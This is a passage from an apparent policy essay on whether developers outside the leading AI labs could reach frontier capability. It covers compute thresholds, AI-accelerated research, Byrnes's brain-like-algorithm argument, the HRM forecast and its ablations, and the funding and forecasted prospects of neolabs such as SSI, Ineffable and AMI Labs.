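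The disclosure alarmed people who want to limit dangerous AI by monitoring large computing clusters. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) worried that clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be, or already be, enough to train a dangerous model. Another forum user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's largest models could have used more computing power, given the word "most" in the disclosure. Nesov guessed that a developer with the newest methods would still need about 10²⁶ FLOP to match Claude Fable 5.0, one of those larger models.

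Kaplan also wrote that better algorithms had dominated the recent growth in what models can do. This seems to contradict Mertens and colleagues, who found that compute dominated. The difference is partly because their data end well before the models Kaplan describes, and partly because they counted only the compute used to train each model. If a lab spends a billion dollars on experiments and finds a method that halves the cost of training, Mertens and colleagues would count the saving as better technology, even though finding the method took compute. Kaplan still calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

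OpenAI's record of how well its models predict text shows how hard it is to separate the effects of better methods and more compute. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham fitted two straight lines to the models' loss, which is the logarithm of perplexity. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. Under a normal scaling law, each equal drop in loss takes a larger multiple of compute than the last, so the steeper fall suggests that the methods improved. But if OpenAI was also catching up on delayed scaling, as gw thinks, more compute explains part of the fall.

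Loss also does not reflect one important kind of breakthrough. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3 had roughly the same pre-training loss but capability scores of 127 and 149. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. An outsider could find such an idea without training a better predictor of text, by starting from an open-weight model that someone else had paid to train.

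### When AI does the research

AI systems now do a growing share of finding new methods, and it isn't obvious whom this helps, since outsiders can rent very capable models too. On 23 November 2026 Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song posted a new algorithm for finding a minimum spanning tree, the set of links with the smallest total weight that connects every point in a network. The algorithm uses no randomness, and its running time grows in proportion to the size of the network. Computer scientists had been looking for such an algorithm for decades. According to Scott Aaronson's blog post *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026), the three wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", in this case OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Their own part was to check, simplify and explain the result.

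This is a striking example of what outsiders can do with a rented model, but it comes from a field where a person can check an idea by reading a proof. Testing a new way of training AI usually requires training a model. Rented models can supply the ideas and write the code, but outsiders still have to find chips for the experiments.

Renting a model may sometimes give outsiders better help than a large lab gets from its own models. *My picture of the present in AI* suggests that Anthropic's best public models might be better for engineering than OpenAI's internal ones. If so, Anthropic's customers could be getting a larger speedup than OpenAI. This only works while the best labs keep selling access, and if a lab holds back its strongest model, only that lab benefits from it.

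The best evidence on how much such help speeds up research comes from METR, an evaluator that spent 11 weeks examining the pace of research at Anthropic. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the results. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. The estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times as fast, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks. METR tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic redacted much of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the reasoning.

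Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works out what doubling the pace of AI progress would imply for individual researchers. Progress also comes from larger training runs, so methods would have to improve about two to three times as fast. If labour and experiments matter equally in finding better methods, and the compute for experiments stays the same, doubling the rate of improvement takes about four times as much labour and tripling it takes about nine. Cotra raises the present estimate to about ten times because each new improvement is harder to find than the last. Anthropic's staff informally report a figure of about twelve.

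Other writers doubt that AI assistance explains this much of the acceleration. Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that a lab with faster researchers would also give them more chips, and that counting those chips brings AI's share of the speedup below half. The forum user nostalgebraist notes in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (a thread begun in 2024) that OpenAI's progress sped up about twofold in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's similar speedup in late 2025 might come from the same advance, reached later.

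Tadepalli uses a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, that also helps to compare a lab with an outsider:

progress in methods ∝ labour⁰·⁵⁵ × research compute⁰·⁴⁵

If a lab has 100 times as much research compute and labour as an outsider, its progress under the formula is 100 times as fast. If the outsider could rent enough AI labour to match the lab's, the lab would still have 100 times the research compute, but its progress would be only about eight times as fast. If AI instead gives both sides ten times as much labour, each speeds up about 3.5-fold and the lab's progress is still 100 times as fast as the outsider's.

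Outsiders are unlikely to match a large lab's labour, because AI workers also need chips. A lab can run many more AI workers, at cost rather than retail price, and may have a better model to run them on. If its internal model made its labour twice as productive as an outsider's, the eightfold advantage would become almost twelvefold. Epoch AI expects that as AI does more of the research, the frontier labs' lead in capability could grow even if the gap in compute does not.

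How much a shortage of chips holds outsiders back depends on whether clever researchers can make up for running fewer experiments. Davidson (2026, *Updates from METR report*) thinks the speed-up at Anthropic rules out the strongest claims that a lack of experiments limits progress, since extra labour roughly doubled the pace before compute became an obstacle. But a limit could still appear as AI takes over more of the work. Davidson adds that progress might slow if the value of the best ideas only becomes clear in ever larger training runs. In that case, owning chips would matter more.

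A formula for steady progress also does not predict rare discoveries well. A new paradigm might need only one person to ask the right question, and thousands of outsiders with good AI assistants can try a wider range of questions than a few labs that mostly work on the same kind of model. In early 2026, the agents Prime Intellect used for research on optimizers were poor at coming up with new ideas, but the spanning-tree result suggests that this weakness is fading, at least where an idea is easy to check. But outsiders who all rent the same two or three models may get the same suggestions.

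AI assistance should help the large labs most once an outsider has shown that something works. Reproducing a known result is a well-defined task with a clear test of success, and METR measured Anthropic's speed-up on this kind of work. A large lab can also assign many copies of its best model to the task at once. An outsider's lead would then be shorter than in past cases, though careless developers could also rent models to reproduce the method.

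## Could a small team build something dangerous before anyone noticed?

A developer with a thousandth of a leading lab's compute could overtake it only with a method far more efficient than any in the history of language models. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the Astera Institute, thinks such a method exists because the human brain uses one. In June 2025 he argued that a small group could discover it with little money and give the world almost no warning. He usually says it is probably 5 to 25 years away.

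### From the brain to a graphics chip

Byrnes points out that humans invented farming, mathematics and rockets with nobody to copy, using a brain design that has hardly changed since their ancestors lived on the African savannah. A learning method that can do such things must therefore exist. He thinks language models instead get most of their ability from imitating human text, so they do well on subjects the text covers but can't keep building new knowledge for years.

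He then argues that the brain's method must be fairly simple. People have only about 25,000 genes, which have to specify the rest of the body as well as the brain. The cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, consists of about 100 million similar units, which Byrnes believes start out more or less random and learn from experience. If he is right, the genes contain a general recipe for learning that a programmer could write down.

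Finding a simple recipe wouldn't require a big laboratory. Byrnes expects it to come from researchers who experiment with toy models and post their results online. He guesses that one consumer graphics chip might be enough to train a system to human level, though that could take many months. In practice, he expects researchers to use at least about ten H100s and finish in a couple of weeks. Ten H100s for two weeks would cost about $10,000 at $3 per chip-hour.

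The argument that there would be little warning depends on how the new system would learn. Language models became useful early because they copy what people already know. A system that starts from nothing can't do this, so it might do little that interests anyone until it can reason and pick up new subjects by itself. Byrnes compares it to AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, which took a lot of work to reach the level of a skilled human and very little more to go far beyond it.

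Byrnes estimates that getting from the first impressive results to superintelligence (AI that far outdoes people at almost every kind of thinking) would take perhaps 0 to 30 person-years of research. Fifteen people could do even 30 person-years of work in two years. By then, he thinks, tens of thousands of groups around the world would have enough computing power to train such a system themselves.

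In February 2026, after coding agents had improved greatly, Byrnes restated the argument in an interview. He conceded that, if asked beforehand, he probably wouldn't have predicted how powerful language models would become. He has also stopped saying that they will "plateau", since they may keep getting better at many things. But he still doubts that they can invent a new field and then build on it, because their new ideas stay in the text they are working with and never enter their weights.

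He also compared language models to aeroplanes and the future method to a rocket. An aeroplane engineer might see no use for a heat-resistant tile that is essential to some spacecraft. Likewise, someone could publish an important part of the future method and attract little interest because it doesn't improve language models.

### Does a small genome mean a simple method?

The human brain proves that a physical system can learn the way people do, but the genome is weak evidence that the learning method is simple. The genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes, and the code for training a transformer is a tiny fraction of that size. A learning method could fit in the genome and still be much more complicated than anything in today's AI.

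One commenter on Byrnes's essay pointed out that he infers a core algorithm simpler than language models from the brain, which is messier than they are. Another suspected that the body assembles parts of the algorithm as it develops, so counting only what is in the genes would underestimate how much a programmer has to write. Byrnes can answer that engineers need only the learning rule and can leave out the messy details, but nobody yet knows how many of those details the rule depends on.

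Byrnes himself says that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers of the cortex do, and that the simulations supporting some of them have no practical use. He takes this as a sign that an important idea is still missing. It is just as much a sign that the idea is hard to find, because decades of work and billions of dollars haven't produced it. Byrnes adds that progress could come abruptly, because once somebody understood the outline, about 100,000 existing papers on the details of the brain would help researchers fill in the rest.

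Other people think AI researchers already have the main idea. One commenter cited Beren Millidge, a neuroscientist who believes that machine learning has worked out many of the cortex's secrets. Another thought that the cortex and the transformer both build a predictive model of the world, and that language models lack something like the older parts of the brain beneath the cortex. If so, the missing piece would be added to a language model, which would favour the labs with the best models.

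Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, and a commenter observed that these match it without substantially beating it. Data and compute may therefore be limiting all of these designs, in which case a cleverer design would gain little. But they all learn to predict text by much the same procedure, and the limit could instead lie in that procedure, which Byrnes expects to change.

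### Why a sudden jump would be unusual

Paul Christiano, who led OpenAI's early work on learning from human feedback, has long argued that very profitable technologies rarely arrive in one jump. Weaker versions usually come first and attract investors and competitors, who improve them step by step, so many people are working on the technology by the time the strong version exists. If AI follows this pattern, an early and inefficient form of the brain's method should appear in products well before anyone can train a superintelligence on ten chips.

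The large labs' computing power strengthens this objection. If the finished method needs ten chips for two weeks, a company with 100,000 chips could get the same result in the same time from a version 10,000 times less efficient. Researchers will probably find an inefficient version first, so the company should have a working system before the small team does. But the company would have to know about the idea and think it worth trying, and as Alexander argues, the labs have little interest in new paradigms while language models keep improving.

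Byrnes accepts that sudden jumps are rare but lists some exceptions: wheels on suitcases, the original Bitcoin, the "torpedo" baseball bat of 2025 and, arguably, the nuclear chain reaction. The suitcase and the bat show that people can overlook a simple, profitable idea for decades, but not that such an idea can suddenly make somebody powerful. The chain reaction did, though Byrnes acknowledges that it first required advances in nuclear physics. He replies that AI may also require a discovery that nobody has made yet.

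Byrnes also mentions causal inference, the study of how to tell whether one thing causes another. He says researchers were confused about it for decades before Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. This example supports his view that experts can take a long time to find a simple idea, but it doesn't show how quickly somebody could exploit one.

Byrnes uses the history of language models to argue that a new paradigm would mature quickly. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he contrasts two views of how machine learning advances. In the first, which he loosely associates with Christiano, researchers soon get close to the best an approach can do with the available data and hardware. In the second, they need thousands of person-years to find a long series of improvements that together multiply efficiency many times over.

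Byrnes thinks learning algorithms have improved less than tenfold since the transformer, apart from one correction to how developers size their models, so he mostly sides with the view he associates with Christiano. If the next paradigm also came close to its full strength early on, competitors would have little time to notice it and catch up. Byrnes therefore shares a premise with Christiano's side of the debate but reaches the opposite conclusion about sudden jumps.

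He admits the analogy is not strong evidence, but he expects a brain-like system to develop even faster than language models did, because it wouldn't depend on training data and each experiment would need little compute. The same history also suggests that small teams may be at a disadvantage, since MIT FutureTech's *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the past decade's gains in training efficiency to methods that help more as compute grows.

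### The price of a human lifetime

One commenter on Byrnes's essay suggests that nobody would have found the method before now because, until recently, few researchers could run even one experiment using as much computing as a human brain does in a lifetime. The commenter estimates this at roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP, which cost about $200,000 in 2025, and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. Under the assumptions behind the $10,000 figure for Byrnes's ten chips, the cost would be nearer $600,000, but a startup could afford either amount. Past failures are therefore weak evidence of what researchers might find when they can run dozens of these experiments.

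The commenter thought that this consideration and the growing investment in AI research shouldn't, by themselves, raise anyone's estimate of the chance of human-level AI within ten years above about 25 percent. Byrnes predicts that the new paradigm will need a thousandth of the compute that developers used to train language models in 2022. A thousandth of GPT-4's training compute is about 2 × 10²² FLOP, or a fifteenth of the commenter's figure for a human lifetime.

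Memory may be a bigger obstacle than arithmetic. The brain has around 100 trillion connections, and another commenter treated each as roughly one parameter. At one byte each, the parameters would fill 100 terabytes, thousands of times more than a consumer graphics chip can hold. Storing them would take more than 1,000 H100s and cost around $4,000 an hour, which a well-funded startup could pay but a hobbyist couldn't.

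The brain might also use far more connections than a good design would need. Evolution seems to have produced human reasoning in a short time, largely by enlarging a chimpanzee-like brain, so it had little opportunity to make the design efficient. The brain's number of connections is therefore better evidence of how many are sufficient than of how many are necessary. The single-chip version of Byrnes's scenario requires a design with far fewer connections than the brain, but the version in which a startup spends a few million dollars doesn't.

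### A forecast with a deadline

Byrnes's timeline is too long to check yet, but *I am worried about near-term non-LLM AI developments*, which cites similar intuitions about the brain, made a prediction with a date. It gave about a 75 percent chance that a new kind of language model would match GPT-4 with at most a tenth as many parameters before 1 February 2026. The model had to come from research on systems that learn continuously or refine their answers internally, and adapted transformers and distilled copies of larger models didn't count. The author expected it to come from a small lab such as Sapient, the Singapore company behind the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM).

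HRM runs two small modules repeatedly, whereas an ordinary transformer sends its input through a stack of layers once. The slow module tracks the overall plan, and the fast one works out the details. After each round, HRM produces a complete answer and a score for whether to stop. If it continues, it feeds its work back in to try to improve the answer.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Model* (2025), Sapient tested this design on hard Sudoku puzzles, on finding the shortest way through 30-by-30 mazes, and on ARC-AGI. Each ARC-AGI puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. HRM solved 41 percent of the puzzles in the first version of ARC-AGI after training on only about 1,000 puzzles, with no general training on text.

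The forecaster was struck that HRM had thousands of times fewer parameters than OpenAI's o3-mini, the next model on the list. Others thought this compared a specialized model with a general one. One commenter noted that AlphaZero probably had about 23 million parameters, close to HRM's 27 million, and nobody took its skill at Go as a sign that it could learn language. The forecaster also noted that a brain uses about as much power as a light bulb. A commenter replied that this is better evidence about neurons as hardware than about the brain's learning method.

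Most people who estimated the forecast's probability put it well below 75 percent. A public prediction market on a similar question stood at 12 percent and later at 9 percent. One critic noticed that the terms were looser than they seemed. GPT-4 reportedly had 1.8 trillion parameters, so a model with 180 billion would have counted as ten times smaller. Ordinary open-weight models with about 70 billion already performed roughly as well as GPT-4, so the demanding part of the forecast was the new design.

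### What produced the puzzle scores

ARC Prize, the nonprofit that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, tested HRM on puzzles it keeps off the internet. *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, which it published in August 2025, reports that HRM solved 32 percent of the hidden puzzles from the benchmark's first version but only 2 percent of those from the harder second version. ARC Prize considered the first score impressive for such a small model.

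The testers then changed one part of the system at a time. When they replaced the two modules with an ordinary transformer of the same size, the score came within about 5 percentage points of HRM's, even though they hadn't tuned the transformer. The loop that feeds the model's output back into it mattered much more. Letting the model revise its answer once added 13 points, and going from one round to eight doubled the score. Most of the benefit came from using the loop during training. A model trained with up to 16 rounds did over 15 points better on its first attempt than one trained without revision.

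HRM also depended on training with the worked examples from the puzzles on which Sapient would test it. This wasn't cheating, because the final answers stayed hidden. But when ARC Prize removed all the other puzzles from the training data, the score fell only from 41 to 31 percent, so HRM was mostly learning each test puzzle separately. When it answers, it sees only the new grid and a label for the puzzle, not the worked examples, so it must have learned in training what the label means. Unlike a person, it therefore can't attempt a puzzle it hasn't trained on.

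Later studies agree that the loop mattered more than the brain-inspired division into two modules. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) replaced both modules with a single two-layer network with 7 million parameters. It outperformed HRM, scoring 45 percent on ARC-AGI-1 and 8 percent on ARC-AGI-2. *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?* (2026) also treats the two-module structure as not essential.

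*Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (2026) compared five designs on grid puzzles. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) and two kinds of looped transformer steadily corrected their mistakes over 16 steps, while the designs without a loop still had more than 30 squares wrong at the end. The loop improves results on this kind of problem, but any lab that builds transformers can add one.

After ARC Prize's analysis and the release of GPT-5, which did well as an agent, the forecaster thought the prediction less likely to come true but remained worried about the wider line of research. *2025 in AI predictions*, a yearly review of such forecasts, marked the prediction false on 2 January 2026, a month before its deadline.

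### A language version, four months late

Sapient did not adapt its design to language until May 2026. *HRM-Text* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with a billion parameters, trained in 46 hours on 16 H100s for about $1,472. The model scored 60.7 percent on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, and 84.5 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Open models with 2 to 7 billion parameters got similar results after training with 96 to 432 times as much compute.

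That result is remarkable for the price of a laptop, but well short of GPT-4's 86.4 percent on MMLU in 2023. HRM-Text can handle only 4,096 tokens at a time, whereas the model in the forecast had effectively no limit. It is also not a chat assistant, according to its download page, Sapient Intelligence's *HRM-Text-1B*.

Most of the saving in compute doesn't seem to come from the new design. Language models usually learn by predicting all of a text. HRM-Text trained only on questions and answers, and it learned to predict just the answers. It can also relate every word of a question to every other word, including later ones, while an ordinary language model looks only backwards. Wang and colleagues tried these changes on a standard transformer as well, with the same amount of compute each time:

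| Design and training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer that predicts the whole text | 40.6% | 48.4% |
| Transformer that predicts only the answers | 47.7% | 69.8% |
| The same, with full view of the question | 53.2% | 75.1% |
| HRM with both changes | 60.7% | 84.5% |

The changes in training account for about 60 percent of the gain on MMLU and about three-quarters on GSM8K, though these shares depend on the order in which the changes are made. With ordinary training, HRM beat the transformer by only 3 points on MMLU but by 18 on GSM8K, so the design seems to help with multi-step problems. Still, an ordinary transformer got most of the way to HRM-Text's scores for the same money.

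The model was also less independent than it looks, because some of its training data consists of answers that larger models wrote. The $1,472 leaves out the cost of training those models. Much of the remaining data came from collections of short tasks, which look more like test questions than ordinary writing does. Wang and colleagues checked whether the training data included the test questions themselves and found a possible effect on only one benchmark, where the model did almost as well on questions that were definitely new. They haven't yet shown that the savings continue beyond a billion parameters.

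Others have since built on this work at a similar scale. *CosmicFish-HRM* (2026) puts HRM's repeated processing inside a small language model. *Mimir* (August 2026) uses Sapient's language design in a model with under 2 billion parameters and classifies that design as a kind of looped transformer. The design might not have counted as a new architecture by the forecaster's criteria.

Much of the research is still limited to puzzles. *Scaling to Tens of Thousands of Test-Time Iterations with Loop-Native Attention Residuals* (October 2026) tests its models on Sudoku, mazes and ARC-AGI. It compares them with language models including DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, both well over a year old by then. This research has not produced anything close to a small model that rivals frontier models.

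### How much one missed deadline proves

The failed forecast is a reason to trust people who start from how rarely new designs succeed. The forecaster had given a 25 percent chance to what happened, while the prediction market's estimate was about 90 percent, so the result favours the market by between three and four to one. It also counts against assuming that because a tiny model does well on a narrow test, a larger version will do well on everything.

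It is much weaker evidence about Byrnes's argument. Suppose a new paradigm has a 50 percent chance of arriving within 15 years, the middle of his range, and is equally likely to arrive at any time. Its chance of arriving in any particular six months is then only about 2 percent, so six months without one should hardly change anyone's mind. HRM-Text didn't test his idea either, since it still learns by imitating text. A better test would be whether language models can keep building on their own discoveries over long periods, which Byrnes says they can't.

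The episode is also some evidence about whether people would notice. HRM attracted millions of views on social media, and within about two months independent testers had found out why it worked. Their run on the hidden puzzles cost $148.50. But Sapient wanted the attention and had published its paper and code. If a team had kept a similar result secret, outside testers would have had nothing to examine.

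Even a public result can be hard to interpret in time. Byrnes expects the forerunner of a dangerous system to look like a niche project with a few good scores and some enthusiastic supporters. HRM fit that description in the summer of 2025. It turned out to be harmless, as most such projects will, but if Byrnes is right about how little work would remain, two months of testing could take up much of the warning time.

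## Who outside the leading labs is looking for a different approach?

Sapient, one of the neolabs looking for something better than today's language models, spent less than $1,500 training its own language model. Several other neolabs have raised a billion dollars or more for the search, most of them before releasing a product. Universities are searching too, with far fewer chips, and some governments are paying for part of the work.

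### Predicting the world instead of text

Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, left Meta, where he was chief AI scientist, in late 2025. He founded Advanced Machine Intelligence Labs (AMI Labs) in Paris because he doubts that language models can reach human-level AI. Fortune (2025) reported that he hoped to raise about €500 million. By March 2026 he had raised $1.03 billion from investors who valued the company at $3.5 billion before their investment, according to Bloomberg Government's *Yann LeCun’s New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026).

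AMI Labs is building world models, which predict how their surroundings will change. It trains them to predict a summary of what will happen rather than every pixel of the next moment of a video, because much of what a camera records, such as the fluttering of leaves, is unpredictable.

LeCun's design for this is the joint embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. One network, the encoder *E*, turns an observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor *P*, takes the numbers for the present observation *x* and a possible action *a*, and predicts the numbers for a later observation *y*. Training reduces the error

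‖*P*(*E*(*x*), *a*) − *E*(*y*)‖²

The encoder could give every observation the same numbers, which would make the predictor always right without the system learning anything, so the training procedure has to prevent this. A properly trained model can plan by predicting the results of many action sequences and choosing the one that ends nearest to a goal.

LeCun's group at Meta tested the idea in 2025 with a model called V-JEPA 2. It learned from more than a million hours of video, then from less than 62 hours of robot-arm recordings. It could then control arms in two laboratories it had no data from, picking up objects and placing them where a picture showed. This is impressive for so little robot data, but it is far from general intelligence.

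AMI Labs had released no model of its own by October 2026, according to FutureSearch, a company that uses AI to make forecasts. Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) describes papers from LeCun's circle that supported JEPA's training target in theory but found current models brittle. ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026) reports that in September Michael Rabbat, AMI Labs' head of world models, said the company was still in a "research and building phase" and declined to discuss products.

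The company promises to publish its research and release open-source software. If it keeps that promise and its approach works, careless developers will be able to read the method as soon as the large labs can.

Other world models are closer to what the large labs already build. World Labs, founded by Fei-Fei Li, who created the ImageNet image dataset, announced one that generates images, video and three-dimensional scenes. *Atlas* (2026) describes it as a kind of transformer that performs better with more training compute. If this approach proves most successful, the companies with the most chips will have an advantage.

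### Learning from experience

David Silver led reinforcement learning at Google DeepMind and worked on AlphaGo and AlphaZero, its game-playing programs. His London company, Ineffable Intelligence, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a $5 billion valuation, as Kahn reported in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’* (2026). This was the largest seed round, or first major fundraising, in European history.

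In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a reward. Language model developers use this after a model has learned from human text. Ineffable wants to leave out the human text and build a "superlearner" that discovers everything from its own experience. Google Cloud (2026), which will supply the company's chips, says the superlearner should rediscover and then surpass language, science and mathematics.

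AlphaZero is the best evidence that something like this could work. Given only the rules, it learned Go and chess by playing against itself, and became better than any human. But a board game has a clear winner, and a computer can play millions of games quickly. Scientific theories are much harder to score, and physical experiments take time. Ineffable has to find rewards and practice environments that let a system learn general knowledge the way the rules of Go let AlphaZero learn the game.

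Of these companies, Ineffable is pursuing the approach most like the one that worries Steven Byrnes, in which a system starts with almost no knowledge and may do little of interest until it becomes very capable. Byrnes expects such a system to need perhaps ten H100 chips, but Google Cloud says that learning from experience takes "enormous computational scale" because the system has to generate its own data. Google Cloud has a commercial interest in this claim, but AlphaZero's training supports it. DeepMind used 5,000 of Google's AI chips to generate the games and only 64 to train the network on them.

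Ineffable plans to run one of the largest clusters of Nvidia's new Vera Rubin chips on Google Cloud, though neither company has said how large. FutureSearch found that Ineffable had released no models, papers or products by October.

### Learning from less data

Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company, wants models to learn from much less data. By its account, people see at most a few billion tokens of text by adulthood. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion, several thousand times as many. The comparison somewhat overstates people's advantage, because they also learn from everything they see, hear and touch, and are born with brains that evolved to learn.

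A method that closed even part of this gap would help most where data is scarce, as in robotics and much of science. It would also help developers who can't afford to collect or license huge datasets. It wouldn't necessarily save compute, since a model might learn more from each sentence by processing it for far longer.

The company raised $180 million in January 2026 and had at most ten employees, according to startups.gallery's *Flapping Airplanes*. At $3 per chip-hour, the whole sum would buy a little under 10²⁶ FLOP, about enough for one training run at the upper end of the range for most of Anthropic's 2026 models. The founders can therefore afford many small experiments, but would need a partner or more money to build a frontier model.

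Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes* says Flapping Airplanes was set up to offer researchers the independence and long horizons of a PhD, with pay closer to that of big technology companies. Sequoia is an investor, so its confidence in the idea is weak evidence. But the arrangement addresses a real problem, because researchers who want to spend years on an unpopular idea have had to choose between the freedom of a university and the salary and chips of a large company.

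### Safe Superintelligence and Discovery Loop

Outsiders know little about the approach Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is taking. Its co-founder Ilya Sutskever was one of AlexNet's three creators and later OpenAI's chief scientist. The company plans to sell nothing until it has built a safe superintelligence, so it has no product for rivals to study. Nvidia (2026) said in July that SSI had spent two years on "a new research direction" and that Nvidia had seen some of this work before investing.

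SSI will get access to Vera Rubin chips that should increase its compute about tenfold. Nvidia did not disclose how much it invested in SSI, but eWeek's *Nvidia Backs Ilya Sutskever’s SSI With Reported $5B Investment* (2026) gives the reported amount as $5 billion. FutureSearch adds earlier rounds and estimates that SSI, which has around 50 people, has raised about $8 billion in total. Sutskever says SSI has "research that is worthy of scaling up". He could be right, but only people who are selling the research, funding it or supplying its chips have vouched for it.

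Discovery Loop is developing a way to search for new methods rather than pursuing a particular one. According to GeekWire, the company's AI agents propose experiments, run them, evaluate the results and repeat the process thousands of times. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left Google after 27 years to found Discovery Loop in August 2026 with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le.

Dean reported in *Our Seed Round* (2026) that by 2 December the company had raised $1.2 billion, hired 43 people and run more than 5,000 of these automated loops. Dean also writes that its staff are at least ten times as productive as people elsewhere "based on various metrics", but doesn't name them. The company hasn't published a benchmark result or a paper to support this, and the number of loops doesn't show how many found anything useful.

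This kind of search could improve existing methods without leading to a new paradigm, as Prime Intellect's agents did. Discovery Loop has better-known researchers and far more money, and AI has become more inventive since then. But Discovery Loop will still have to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, which are automating their own research with more chips and unreleased models.

### How far outside are they?

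Many of the people now working outside the leading labs learned their trade inside them, and Google has money in most of their companies.

| Company | Reported funding | Founders' background | Google's role |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | About $8 billion | Sutskever and Daniel Levy, who lead it, came from OpenAI | Investor and chip supplier |
| Discovery Loop | $1.2 billion | All four came from Google | Investor and cloud provider |
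| Ineffable Intelligence | $1.1 billion | Five of seven came from Google DeepMind | Investor and cloud provider |
| AMI Labs | $1.03 billion | LeCun came from Meta; his chief executive ran a health-technology startup | None announced |
| Flapping Airplanes | $180 million | None of the three came from a senior post at a frontier lab | Investor, through a venture fund |

The count for Ineffable includes six people who joined in 2026 and took the title of cofounder, months after Silver started the company. LeCun left Meta, which is also an outsider.

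The investors also overlap. Nvidia has invested in SSI, Ineffable and AMI Labs. LeCun and Hinton are among the more than 200 individual investors in Discovery Loop. Radical Ventures, which expects larger companies to absorb most neolabs, co-led Discovery Loop's fundraising with one other firm.

These ties make it less likely that a neolab could make a breakthrough without any large lab hearing of it. They also make it easier for a large lab to absorb a neolab, since Google already knows the founders and runs many of the chips they use. But a shareholder with a small stake has no automatic right to see a company's research, and a cloud provider shouldn't read its customers' code. The public didn't learn what SSI was working on from Google's investment in it, and Google may not have either.

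Founders who leave the leading labs also take knowledge with them. Silver and Dean know which approaches Google tried and abandoned, which helps them avoid dead ends that a university group might spend years on. But Google DeepMind's safety framework doesn't apply to employees after they leave, so a policy that relies on labs' own precautions doesn't cover these founders once they start work somewhere else.

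### When could a neolab reach the frontier?

FutureSearch's *The Neolabs Are a Bet Against Superintelligence* forecasts when six neolabs will first have a frontier model. FutureSearch first published it in August 2026, on the day Discovery Loop launched, but the dates below draw on evidence up to October. The intervals run from the 10th to the 90th percentile:

| Neolab | Median date | Interval | Median compute, end of 2028 |
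|---|---|---|---|
| Safe Superintelligence | April 2031 | November 2027 to July 2039 | 0.29 gigawatts |
| Reflection AI | October 2031 | June 2028 to never | 0.12 gigawatts |
| Thinking Machines Lab | January 2032 | July 2028 to June 2041 | 0.9 gigawatts |
| Ineffable Intelligence | October 2036 | August 2029 to never | 0.16 gigawatts |
| Discovery Loop | January 2038 | June 2029 to never | 0.21 gigawatts |
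| AMI Labs | June 2039 | September 2030 to never | 0.028 gigawatts |

A model counts as frontier if it ranks in the top five on a recognised index. An unreleased model counts if reporting and independent experts credibly establish that it is in the same class. Gigawatts measure the electricity that a company's data centres draw, a rough guide to how many chips it can run.

Reflection AI and Thinking Machines build language models, as the leading labs do, and their first ones show how hard it is to catch up that way. By October 2026, Thinking Machines' Inkling scored 25 and Reflection's Beam 1.0 scored 30 on the index kept by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, where fifth place required 54.

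FutureSearch concludes that OpenAI or Anthropic will probably build superintelligence before any neolab has "anything serious", so investors in neolabs must be betting that language models will stall. Some may simply hope to make money when a larger company buys the startup.

The medians are less reassuring than they look, because the worry is a small chance of something very bad. Each of the six companies has at least a 10 percent chance of having a frontier model by September 2030. If each had exactly a 10 percent chance, independent of the others, the chance that at least one succeeds would be 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. The figure would be higher because SSI and Reflection have better than 10 percent odds. But the chances aren't independent, since a stall in language models or a shortage of chips would affect several companies at once, which lowers the figure.

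The compute forecasts show roughly how much compute a neolab's idea would have to save for the lab to overtake OpenAI. FutureSearch compares them with the ten gigawatts that OpenAI's Stargate data centres are heading towards. SSI would have about 34 times less compute than that, Ineffable about 63 times less and AMI Labs about 360 times less. At the scale of 2017, the transformer needed about 77 times less compute than its predecessor. An idea that good could put SSI or Ineffable in the lead until OpenAI copied it, but it wouldn't be enough for AMI Labs.

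There are good reasons not to rely heavily on these forecasts. They come largely from AI forecasters, which Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes as language models that a program guides through a long research process. Metaculus' *FutureEval* reports that human professionals have beaten such systems by a large margin in every season of live tournaments so far. No forecaster, human or AI, has much of a track record on questions whose answers are a decade away.

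The definition of a frontier model is also too narrow for this question. Artificial Analysis mostly tests language models, so AMI Labs could build an excellent system for controlling robots and never appear in the rankings, as FutureSearch acknowledges. FutureSearch also treats a takeover as one way a company could "never" reach the frontier independently. If Ineffable made a historic discovery in 2028 and Google bought it a month later, the forecast could count Ineffable as a failure.

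### What universities can afford

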